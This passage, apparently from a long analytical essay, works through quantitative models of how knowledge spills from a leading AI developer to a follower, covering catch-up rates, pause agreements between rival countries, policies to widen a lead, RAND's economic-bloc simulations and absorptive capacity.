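| 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

With one-way transfer, the follower also ends up with more of the improvement than the leader that made it, the same oddity as before. A model in which the leader learns nothing from the follower can't produce joint self-amplification, which depends on the product of the two transfers. When each developer's own gain is 0.7, that product must exceed 0.09, so if the transfer to the follower is 0.5, the transfer back to the leader must exceed 0.18.

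Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between two otherwise identical developers with similar capabilities can be read as one's lead over the other. This lead grows only if own gain minus transfer exceeds 1, whereas joint progress amplifies itself if own gain plus transfer exceeds 1. Developers with an own gain of 1.2, Forethought's median for r, would drift apart if they shared nothing. A transfer of 0.5 each way raises the sum to 1.7 and lowers the difference to 0.7, which makes the race both faster and closer. Burtsev's paper doesn't include this numerical example or interpret the difference as a lead, but both follow from its equations.

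The gap closes faster when research is faster. In the case with own gains of 0.7, half the gap closes in 30 months if software doubles every six months and gets harder to improve at Forethought's median rate (ignoring the delay before an improvement pays off). If software instead doubles every eleven days, half the gap closes in about eight weeks.

In Burtsev's model, the leader's advances speed up the follower's research, and they keep doing so after the leader stops advancing. This avoids the implausible halt in spillover that occurs when only a share of each new discovery leaks, but it makes the result depend on how well the follower can use the leader's advances.

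Burtsev also simulates three developers. When they share little and the strongest is just at the threshold by itself, their capabilities gradually diverge, and the first to reach superintelligence takes 6.1 years to get there from AGI (broadly competent AI). When all three are below the threshold but share a lot, the first takes 2.8 years, even though research effort is 20% lower. The parameters are illustrative, and Burtsev assumes the level of effort.

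Effort could fall much further if developers choose it themselves, because research that helps a rival is worth less to the developer paying for it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each firm does half as much research when everything leaks as when nothing does. Production costs fall by the same amount in both cases, because with full leakage each firm gains as much from its rival's research as from its own. Costs fall most when half the research leaks. However, these firms compete for customers and get no prize for finishing first.

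In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds such a prize and a risk of catastrophe that rises when developers rush. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from 0 to 1 on a capability index, compared with 69 months under a common rule that limits how much of their compute they use for research. If every company published its findings immediately (a leaked share of 1), they would slow to the same pace without the rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research adds. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, companies keep part of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

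## Catch-up in proportion to the gap

A follower can learn from the leader's old discoveries as well as its new ones. If spillover depends on everything the leader knows and the follower doesn't, the simplest rule is that it closes a fixed fraction δ of the capability gap each month:

follower's pace = own research + δG.

Suppose δ is 0.1. If the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's, spillover alone improves the follower's software by about 7% in a month. If it is four times as good, the improvement is about 15%. The follower has less to copy as it catches up, and once the gap is small it must find most of its improvements itself. If the leader stops improving its software, spillover continues but shrinks as the gap closes.

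Gan works the rule out in detail, to find how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development. With C_L and C_F for the two developers' positions on Gan's capability index, the follower advances at

dC_F/dt = A·e^(γt)·φ(C_F)/φ(0) + δ·max(C_L − C_F, 0).

The first term is the follower's own research. A would be the follower's starting speed if its AI stood at 0 on the index, the level at which AI automates machine learning engineering. The factor e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity from growing compute, and φ(C_F)/φ(0) is the boost from better AI. This boost rises tenfold between 0 and 1 on the index. Apart from the different scale, this term is the own-research law with growing compute added. The second term is spillover, which Gan calls algorithmic diffusion, and it falls to zero if the follower takes the lead.

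### Where the gap comes to rest

Gan first solves a simpler case in which nothing accelerates. The leader moves at a constant pace v and the follower's own research at a constant pace q. Each month the leader adds v to the gap, the follower's research removes q and spillover removes δG, so

dG/dt = v − q − δG.

Suppose v is larger than q. When the gap is small, spillover is weak and the leader pulls away. When the gap is large, spillover is strong and the follower gains. The two forces balance at the resting point

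G* = (v − q)/δ,

and a gap that starts at G₀ approaches this point from either side:

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*)·e^(−δt).

The distance from the resting point halves every (ln 2)/δ months, which is six and a half months if δ is 0.106.

Dividing the resting gap by the leader's pace gives the calendar lag. If the follower's own research runs at a share s of the leader's pace, then q = s·v and

steady lag = (1 − s)/δ.

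The leader's pace cancels out of the lag, so while growth is steady, the follower trails by a fixed number of months, whether software doubles every year or every month. With s at 0.2 and δ at 0.133, the lag is six months. From the lag alone, an observer couldn't tell proportional catch-up from a fixed lag until something changed.

Unlike in a fixed-lag model, the follower's own research affects the lag here, though not by much. If the follower doubles its research, the lag shrinks from six months to four and a half. If it stops research altogether, the lag grows only to 1/δ, or seven and a half months. The last result is hard to believe, because a developer with no researchers could hardly use what it copied. Some models therefore let the catch-up rate vary with the size of the gap.

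The follower overtakes only if the leader's pace drops below the follower's own research. The resting point is then negative, and the gap reaches zero after

time to overtaking = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG₀/(q − v)).

If the two paces are equal, the gap keeps shrinking but never closes.

A leader can therefore stay ahead while moving very slowly. In Gan's full calibration, where research accelerates, the leader normally spends half its compute on research but would keep its lead indefinitely with 0.86%. At the point where the follower would draw level, spillover is zero and both developers have equally good AI, so the leader only has to match the follower's own research, which runs at 13.1% of the leader's full speed. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, this takes 0.131², or 1.7%, of the leader's usual research compute, which is 0.86% of its total compute. If the leader spends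 only 0.5% of its total compute on research, it loses its lead after about 20 months.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lag

When the leader stops completely, v is zero. Write u for the ratio of spillover to own research at that moment, so u = δG₀/q. The overtaking formula becomes

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ.

A follower that was keeping pace until then was moving at q + δG₀, so its lag was G₀/(q + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression that depends only on u:

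catch-up time / lag = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u.

A follower that relies entirely on its own research has a u of zero and a ratio of 1, the same as for two developers who share nothing. The ratio rises with u and has no upper limit. Gan's six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which corresponds to a u of about 3.9. (The logarithm of 4.9 is 1.59, and 1.59 × 4.9/3.9 is 2.0.) At that value, spillover supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress, and δ is 1.59/12, or about 13% a month.

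With these values, the follower's year of catching up goes as follows:

| Months since the leader stopped | Share of the original gap remaining | Follower's pace compared with before | Part of that pace due to spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. By the end it advances at a fifth of its initial speed, because spillover shrinks with the gap, leaving only its own research.

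Under the same formula, a leader that slows to half its former pace never loses its lead, because it is still faster than the follower's own research. But the gap shrinks towards 37% of its former size, and the time the follower would need to catch up after a halt falls from twelve months to under seven. A government that slowed its own developers and stopped them later could therefore maintain the stop for less time before the follower caught up.

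### Where the lag and the catch-up time come from

Both targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Its five authors spent "the better part of a week" on proposals for slowing American AI development, and considered the objection that China would win. They put the American lead at 4 to 8 months, and argued that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). They estimated that if the United States halted, China would need "approximately a year to catch up".

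They offered no calculation for either figure. δ and the share of progress due to spillover are calculated from the ratio of the two, so a small change in either judgment can make a large difference. The table keeps the catch-up time at twelve months and varies the lead. It includes a nine-month lead because Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American lead at six to nine months. The last column shows how much of the follower's progress would have to come from spillover if only new discoveries leaked.

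| Lead | Catch-up time / lead | u | Catch-up rate δ, per month | Progress due to spillover | The same, if only new discoveries leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 24% | 94% | 67% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13% | 80% | 50% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 7% | 58% | 33% |
| 9 months | 1.33 | 0.8 | 5% | 45% | 25% |

δ varies more than threefold within the AI Futures Project's range. The estimate of catch-up time matters just as much. With a six-month lead, spillover supplies 58% of China's progress if China would need nine months to catch up, and 94% if it would need eighteen months.

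The follower's estimated dependence on the leader also varies with the spillover rule. If the lead is six months and the follower would take twelve months to catch up after the leader halts, half of the follower's progress before the halt comes from its own work if only new discoveries leak, but a fifth does if spillover is proportional to the gap. Under the proportional rule, the follower slows gradually after the halt instead of dropping to half speed at once, so it must end up much slower for the catch-up to take equally long. Gan's estimate of how much China depends on American research therefore depends partly on the equation, and Gan describes it as implied by the model, not directly measured.

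A direct measurement would have to separate what Chinese developers achieve themselves from what they get from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) draw this distinction in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, and argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They count smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, spying, returning staff and help from American models as capability derived from the United States. Not all of these sources would disappear as the gap closed. Smuggled chips keep working after the leader stops, so in Gan's equation they count as the follower's own research. If China relies heavily on such chips, it could depend heavily on the United States and still catch up quickly.

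*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) provides some statistical evidence on the rule itself. It compares developers' new models with the ones they replaced, one capability at a time. Developers improved most where they lagged, as the rule predicts. Under Gan's rule, a developer should improve faster both when it is weaker and when its rivals are stronger, because either widens the gap, but the study found an effect only for the developer's own weakness. After allowing for the old model's score, a rival score one point higher was associated with a new model's score 0.078 points lower (standard error 0.116), so the true effect could be zero or slightly positive.

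A δ of 10.6% a month would predict a much larger effect. If six months separate a developer's old and new models, nearly half of any extra lead should have reached that developer by the time of the new model. The study suggests diminishing returns as one explanation for the catch-up. Weaker developers may improve faster because easier improvements are still available to them, whether or not they learn from rivals. But the test isn't decisive, because it controls for the calendar quarter, which removes any spillover that lifts all developers and all capabilities together.

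### How much research the follower does itself

In the full calibration, Gan requires the follower to be six months behind the leader, to progress as fast as the leader did six months earlier, and to catch up in twelve months if the leader stops. The follower starts 0.058 below the leader on the capability index. In the first month, spillover closes 10.6% of that gap, or 0.0062, and the follower's own research adds 0.0014. Spillover therefore accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. The catch-up rate is lower than the 13% in the constant-pace version, partly because the follower's own research speeds up during the twelve months.

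The follower in Gan's model is therefore very weak. Its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it, which is 13% of the leader's speed. Estimates of Chinese compute are far higher. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Parrack's follower would thus do research at 53% of the leader's speed. In both cases research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so the two speeds differ because Parrack assumes a much better equipped follower.

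If the follower is as strong as Parrack estimates and still six months behind, spillover must be weak. Solving Gan's equation for that case gives a δ of about 3% a month, with spillover supplying only a quarter of the follower's initial progress. If the leader halted, the follower would then catch up in about seven months instead of twelve. To stay ahead indefinitely, the leader would have to keep about 14% of its compute on research instead of 0.86%.

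The six-month lag, the twelve-month catch-up time and the 1.9-fold speed advantage therefore can't all be right under this rule. Gan calculated the follower's research speed from the first two, so it isn't independent evidence that China is weak. Chinese developers may get less from the same compute, for instance because they have less experience with the largest training runs. But the twelve-month catch-up time seems the least secure of the three figures, because the AI Futures Project gave it as a rough judgment in a single sentence. A government that relies on it to plan a pause might have only seven months.

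### Catch-up time during an agreed pause

If both developers agree to stop and the follower secretly starts again, the leader has until the follower catches up to notice and respond. This time gets shorter as the pause goes on because compute keeps growing. In the main calibration, a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, so if inspectors take ten months to find out, the follower has already overtaken the leader.

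The decline depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from spillover. Own research speeds up as compute grows, but spillover depends only on the gap and stays the same. Gan compares followers that are all six months behind when the pause begins:

| Initial progress from spillover | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Last month in which the agreement holds |
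|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | never |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | never |

The followers in the first four rows also start at the same speed, so the races would look identical at first. Yet the first follower takes twice as long as the fourth to catch up. Without spillover, a follower needs 0.71 of the leader's research capacity to keep pace, because that is what the leader had six months earlier. The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader. It takes 4.4 months to cover ground that took the leader six, because it has more chips than the leader had when it covered that ground.

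The last column comes from a model of bargaining between the two countries. Each pays for monitoring, and a shorter catch-up time requires more of it because inspectors have to find a secret programme sooner. Deterring a rival with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the main follower. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. With the costs and benefits Gan chose, monitoring costs more than that when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. The dates depend heavily on these choices. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

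The decline in catch-up time is better supported than the dates, since it assumes only that compute keeps growing and that the follower can use it. A follower that depends more on spillover is easier to hold to an agreement. If Parrack's estimate of Chinese research is more accurate than Gan's, the agreement in the model would end soon after it started.

### Widening the lead

A government that wants more time can reduce the follower's own research, for example by restricting its access to chips, or reduce spillover by guarding algorithms and preventing distillation. Gan differentiates the catch-up formula to compare the two. For a small cut of p percent, holding the gap at the halt fixed,

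months gained from cutting own research ≈ (p/100) × lag

months gained from cutting δ ≈ (p/100) × (catch-up time − lag).

Slower spillover delays the follower throughout, but it also makes the follower rely more on its own research, which doesn't fade. That is why the second formula subtracts the lag. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, the two measures are equally effective, and a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

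For larger cuts, Gan simulates the full model:

| Intervention | Catch-up time | Longest pause without losing the lead | Chance of catastrophe with that pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 | 13.4 | 24% |
| Follower's own research cut by 25% | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Catch-up rate δ halved | 14.9 | 15.2 | 18% |

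Protecting algorithms seems to work best here, but the cuts differ in size. Halving the follower's own research in the same equation gives a catch-up time of nearly 16 months, slightly longer than halving δ does. Since pace rises with the square root of compute, halving the follower's research would mean removing three quarters of its research compute. Gan doesn't estimate what any of these measures would cost or whether a government could carry them out.

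The last column depends on further assumptions. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single developer at full speed. The chance rises to 80% when both developers race. A pause lowers the risk because safety research continues during it. Gan also assumes that all danger ends when the first developer reaches 1 on the index. If the follower carries on until it reaches 1 too, the chance of catastrophe with a twelve-month pause is 94% instead of 29%.

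The timing of a slowdown also affects how much of its lead the leader keeps. The AI Futures Project considers a cap on assessed risk the ideal form of regulation, partly because it would slow development most when AI is most dangerous. In Gan's simulations, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader alone raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down late, at high capability, and the follower's catch-up time drops to just 1.5 months. Both developers then have very dangerous AI, but only one is taking precautions. If the danger continues after the first arrival, the risk is 99% with or without the ceiling.

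The steady-lag formula can also be used to check Anthropic's claim that policy could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If δ is 13% a month, chip restrictions alone can't secure such a lead, because even a follower that does no research of its own trails a steady leader by only seven and a half months. If the follower's own research stays at a fifth of the leader's pace, a 12-month lead requires halving δ, and a 24-month lead requires cutting it by three quarters.

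The lead would also take years to widen. A six-month lead would grow to about 11 months after two years if δ were halved, and to about 16 months if δ were cut by three quarters. So even very successful measures taken in late 2026 would produce a lead in the lower half of Anthropic's range by the end of 2028. If δ is closer to the 3% that Parrack's estimate implies, the conclusion reverses and chips matter most, because the follower gets little from spillover.

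### A constant rate while research speeds up

Gan keeps δ at 10.6% a month throughout, so the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each month even as research becomes much faster. Over the 18 months that the leader needs to get from 0 to 1 at full speed, better AI makes its research ten times as fast and growing compute multiplies that by 2.8, for a 28-fold increase. Running Gan's equations to the end of that period puts the follower at about 0.35 on the index when the leader reaches 1. The gap has grown elevenfold, from 0.058 to 0.65, while the follower's lag in time has shrunk from six months to about five.

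Whether a constant δ is reasonable depends, as with a fixed lag or a constant leaked share, on how much of the work of copying is research that AI can speed up. This now matters in practice, because AI appears to be speeding up research already. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

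Take a leader whose pace doubles and a follower that starts six months behind, with s at 0.2 and δ at 0.133. The long-run outcome depends on what else speeds up:

| What doubles in speed | Steady lag | Gap compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's research only | 6.8 months | 2.2 times |
| Both developers' research | 6 months | 2 times |
| Both developers' research and the catch-up rate | 3 months | unchanged |

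The first two cases would be hard to tell apart by lag alone, since estimates of the lag vary by more than 0.8 months. But a lag that fell to three months would suggest that copying was speeding up along with research. All three cases assume that δ exceeds the self-improvement feedback κ, because otherwise the gap has no stable equilibrium.

Gan's model also has no flow of knowledge back to the leader. While the leader is ahead, this follows from measuring capability on a single scale, where a developer that is behind can't know anything useful that the leader doesn't. Real developers make different discoveries, so the leader could still learn from a developer that is behind. Knowledge does flow freely in every direction in Gan's case of companies that publish everything at once.

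The omission of spillover from follower to leader matters most after the follower overtakes. If the leader stops for 36 months while the follower keeps going, the follower draws level after twelve months, loses its spillover and continues at the slow pace of its own research. The leader learns nothing from the follower, but the leader still reaches 1 first, at month 39.6, because its compute has grown 64-fold by the time it restarts. It would finish even sooner if it could learn from the follower as the follower had learned from it. A leader overtaken during a pause therefore loses the race only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead.

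## When self-improvement outweighs diffusion

Self-improvement feedback widens a lead, and proportional catch-up narrows it. Both effects grow with the gap, so for two developers with equal compute and the same k, a small gap changes at

dG/dt ≈ (κ − δ)·G, with κ = k × the leader's current pace.

The lead grows if κ exceeds δ and shrinks towards zero if δ is larger, whatever its initial size. The approximation is good even for fairly large gaps. With k at 0.05, it overstates the feedback by 2% if the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's, and by 12% if it is a hundred times as good.

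Because κ rises with the leader's pace, faster research can turn a shrinking lead into a growing one even if leakage stays the same. With a k of 0.05 and software doubling every three months, κ is 1.2% a month, far below the 10.6% that Gan uses for δ. Research would have to become about nine times faster for κ to exceed δ. Forethought's median estimate of the speed-up from full automation is eightfold, which would bring κ close to δ. If δ is only 3% a month, as Parrack's estimate of Chinese research implies, a 2.6-fold speed-up is enough. If k is zero or negative, no speed-up that both developers share can make the gap grow.

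Self-improvement can also come to outweigh diffusion gradually, as κ rises past δ. Under the own-research law, 1/κ falls by 1 every month, so the crossing comes 1/κ − 1/δ months from now, where κ is the current value. After an eightfold speed-up, the crossing is about six weeks away. But under the same law the pace becomes infinite 1/δ months after the crossing, which is nine months in this case, so only the early part of the divergence is believable.

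Gan's equations show the reversal over a longer period. On Gan's capability index, k is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), because research becomes ten times as fast between 0 and 1. Suppose a follower with the leader's compute starts a short distance behind:

| Months since the leader was at 0 | κ, per month | δ, per month | Gap compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 10.6% | 100% |
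| 6 | 5.1% | 10.6% | 66% |
| 12 | 11.2% | 10.6% | 55% |
| 15 | 21% | 10.6% | 63% |
| 18 | 80% | 10.6% | 148% |

The follower gains on the leader for almost a year, but the gap then nearly triples in six months. Extrapolating from the months before the gap widened would have predicted a tie.

If the follower has less compute, so that its research runs at a share s of the leader's speed at equal capability, the equation gains a term:

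dG/dt ≈ (1 − s) × leader's pace + (sκ − δ)·G.

The follower in Gan's calibration is this weak, with s at 0.13, so the feedback sκ stays just below δ until month 18. The gap still grows elevenfold, because the first term rises with the leader's pace. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that self-improvement has overtaken diffusion, since the leader may just be better equipped and speeding up.

### Whether diffusion speeds up too

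The reversal depends on δ staying fixed per calendar month. In Burtsev's model of developers who learn from each other, the pace of research multiplies everything, including the transfer of knowledge. The gap between two similar developers changes at

pace × (k − transfer) × G,

where transfer measures how much each developer's research gains from the other's improvements. A higher pace makes the gap grow or shrink faster but can't switch it from one to the other.

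The truth could lie between the two models. If δ rose with the square root of the pace, reaching the line would take an 84-fold speed-up instead of a ninefold one.

Burtsev also includes a delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. The delay doesn't change where the line is, but it limits the rate at which a gap can widen beyond the line to ln(r) divided by the delay. With r at 1.2 and Burtsev's assumed six-month delay, a gap can grow by only about 3% a month, however fast research becomes. At that rate, it would take almost two years to double. The 80% a month in the table therefore requires a very short development cycle.

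### A model of two economic blocs

RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, built by the economist Tobias Sytsma, is the most detailed application of this comparison between feedback and diffusion. A leader has such an advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model represents economic blocs rather than developers, and its final measure is the income gap between them. It assumes AI can replace human workers in every task.

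RAND tracks the gap in technology quality, x, and the gap in deployment, z, which is how widely each bloc puts AI to work. Both are differences of logarithms, like G. The technology gap follows

dx/dt = temporary head start + λ_x·x + β·z.

Here β represents learning by doing. A bloc that uses more AI gathers more data and experience, so it improves its technology faster. This β is unrelated to the one in the own-research law.

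The coefficient λ_x measures feedback minus diffusion, so it corresponds to κ − δ, measured per year. If it is negative, diffusion is stronger and the technology gap shrinks by itself. At −0.14, half the gap closes in about five years. If it is positive, feedback is stronger and the gap grows faster as it widens, which RAND calls an intelligence explosion. Strong feedback opposed by strong diffusion can give the same λ_x as weak feedback and weak diffusion, although a policy against leaks would have a large effect in the first case and little in the second.

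A lead can also grow when λ_x is negative, because better technology encourages wider deployment:

dz/dt = temporary head start + ρ·x + λ_z·z.

Here ρ is the boost from technology to deployment, and λ_z, always negative, is the rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself. Suppose the technology gap is held at 1. The deployment gap then settles at ρ/|λ_z|, and a deployment gap of that size supports a technology gap of βρ/(λ_x·λ_z). If this is more than 1, each trip round the loop returns more than went in. The lead therefore grows when

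βρ > λ_x·λ_z.

RAND illustrates this "development flywheel" by setting λ_x and λ_z to −0.2 and β and ρ to 0.9. The left side of the condition is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the condition holds easily. With enough hardware, the gaps would double about once a year, even though each gap would shrink on its own.

However, a bloc often wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, and the self-improvement loop then stalls. In RAND's "stable gap" example, βρ is 0.08 and λ_x·λ_z is 0.0225, so only the shortage of hardware keeps the lead from growing without limit.

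Scarce hardware can itself entrench a lead, because the richer bloc can afford to build more of it. More hardware allows more deployment, which improves technology and raises income again. Let μ be the effect of the income gap on hardware investment, and λ_h the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself. This loop diverges when βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ). In the "stable gap" example, the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the hardware loop does not diverge either, though the margin is small.

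### The simulations

RAND ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and investment speed (fast or slow). For each run, it drew the uncertain coefficients uniformly at random. The range was −0.30 to 0.50 for λ_x and 0 to 1 for both β and ρ.

About four fifths of the runs diverged, and this share hardly varied with the head start. Whether a gap eventually grows or shrinks depends on the coefficients, and the head start only determines how large the gap is when the feedback begins to dominate. With fast investment, the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a two-year one. In many of the other diverging runs, the gap stayed far smaller, with the leader on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

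The income gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs. RAND sorts them by what drove the divergence:

- λ_x was positive in 1,942 of them.
- The hardware loop drove 80.
- The development flywheel drove 2.

The flywheel is so rare mainly because growing deployment soon reaches hardware limits, and then the hardware loop takes over. Runs with a positive λ_x typically took about 10 years to reach 100-fold, and the others took about 14.5.

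RAND then tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and hardware investment. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

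| Policy | Strength | λ_x positive | λ_x negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better against the slower loops because it weakens several of their links at once, but the last column is based on only about 80 runs. When λ_x is positive, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower acts early, compared with 11.5% if it waits for a fivefold gap.

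RAND's conclusion that intelligence explosions mostly resist intervention depends heavily on how strong a policy it chose to test. Even strong denial lowers λ_x by only 0.06, so it can turn a positive λ_x negative only if λ_x starts below 0.06. Such values make up 12% of the positive range, close to the 11.5% success rate. Containment doesn't change λ_x at all. A policy that cut κ or raised δ by more could do much better, but the simulations don't show whether a government could achieve that.

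### How much the ranges decide

RAND cites the share of runs that reach 100-fold as evidence that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". But that share depends on the range chosen for λ_x. Five eighths of the range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs start with a positive λ_x. Within RAND's ranges, a positive λ_x always leads to divergence, because the other coefficients can't offset it. The choice of range therefore guarantees divergence in about 62% of all runs, compared with the 79% that diverge in total.

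Whether λ_x is positive matters even more for the extreme outcomes. The income gap reaches 100-fold in about 78% of the runs with a positive λ_x, but in only 5% to 6% of the others. The overall figure of 51% therefore mostly reflects how often λ_x was drawn positive.

The evidence for the bounds is thin. RAND derives the lower bound from studies of how fast research loses its value to the firm that paid for it. The standard assumption is 15% a year, which RAND doubles to allow for faster convergence. But research can become obsolete because someone finds a better method, which doesn't necessarily help a rival catch up.

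For the upper bound, there is no historical precedent, so RAND turns to Forethought's work on software. Software that doubles every six months improves by about 1.4 natural-log units a year. RAND assumes that automation makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after diffusion. The result is

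0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which RAND rounds down to 0.5. The quarter that remains is an assumption about diffusion, the very force that the model is supposed to weigh against feedback. If only 5% of the speed-up remained, the upper bound would be about 0.1. About a quarter of the draws would then be positive, and fewer than a quarter of the runs would reach 100-fold.

The calculation also mixes up two quantities. It gives the number of log units by which the gap grows each year, but the model uses it as λ_x, which is growth per unit of gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model therefore understates the feedback for smaller leads and overstates it for larger ones. With a λ_x of 0.5, for example, the feedback adds 0.05 a year at a gap of 0.1 and 2 a year at a gap of 4, whereas the calculation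 implies 0.5 a year in both cases.

Calculating κ − δ directly gives a much wider spread. The table assumes a k of 0.05 and software that doubles every three months before automation. The results are converted to RAND's yearly scale.

| Speed of research | κ, per month | κ − δ per year, if δ is 10.6% a month | κ − δ per year, if δ is 3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.2% | −1.1 | −0.2 |
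| 2 times | 2.3% | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 8 times | 9.2% | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| 32 times | 37% | +3.2 | +4.1 |

Only three of the eight values fall within RAND's range, which leaves out both fast convergence and the most explosive cases. A whole economy's technology may respond more slowly than AI software in both directions, which would justify a narrower range. But RAND's calculation doesn't show that the range should be mostly positive.

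RAND defends its wide ranges by arguing that precise estimates would be artificial with so little evidence, and that wide ranges help identify relationships that hold across many possible futures. This is a good defence of the results about mechanisms. The flywheel condition, for example, is algebraic, so it shows that a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion regardless of how often the random draws satisfy it. But the share of runs that diverge still can't be read as a probability, and RAND itself says that the results aren't forecasts. Its robustness checks include changes to the 100-fold threshold, capital's share of income and the depreciation rate, but none of the reported checks changes the range for λ_x.

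The coefficients also stay constant for 20 years. RAND advises governments to watch for a shift from convergence to divergence, but in its model λ_x can't change sign unless someone intervenes. So λ_x in RAND's model can't produce the most worrying case in Gan's equations, where a follower catches up for a year and then falls behind as research accelerates.

Constant coefficients make the long-run gaps implausible too. With λ_x at 0.5, the technology gap, which is measured in logarithms, grows by a factor of about 22,000 in 20 years. RAND acknowledges in a footnote that catch-up might strengthen as the gap widens. Fewer leads would then grow, and those that did would level off at a very large gap instead of growing forever. The size of that gap would depend on how much of the leader's knowledge a follower can still use when it is far behind.

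## How much of the leader's knowledge the follower can absorb

A follower can have a rival's research paper, or even its code, and still be unable to do much with it. To use the method, the follower needs people who understand it, computing power to test it and a system good enough to build it into. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. Leahy and Neary (2007) credit Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal with first applying the term to individual firms. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. The paper argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment it cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP.

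Firms get much of this background by doing research, so research produces both discoveries and the ability to use other people's. For a firm with one rival, the model is

new knowledge = own research + γ × (θ × rival's research + knowledge from outside the industry).

As before, θ is the leaked share. The new term γ is absorptive capacity, the fraction of the available knowledge that the firm can use, and it rises with the firm's own research. If γ is zero, the firm learns nothing even when everything leaks. If the knowledge is so simple that anyone can use it, γ is 1 regardless of how much research the firm does, and the model reduces to the plain leaked-share rule.

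Leaks usually weaken the incentive to do research, as they do in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) shows that they can also strengthen it, because a firm's own research raises γ, the share of leaked knowledge it can absorb. Suppose one more unit of research raises γ by 0.01. If the rival leaks 50 units of knowledge, the firm gains the unit it discovered and another half unit from the rival. If the rival leaks 100 units, the firm gains a full unit from the rival on top of its own, so it has more incentive to do the research.

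This learning incentive can outweigh the usual loss if outside knowledge is hard to absorb and the rival's gains do the firm little harm. But in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, the rival's gains do a lot of harm. The result therefore probably applies better to the follower than to the leader, because the follower has much to learn and few secrets that the leader wants.

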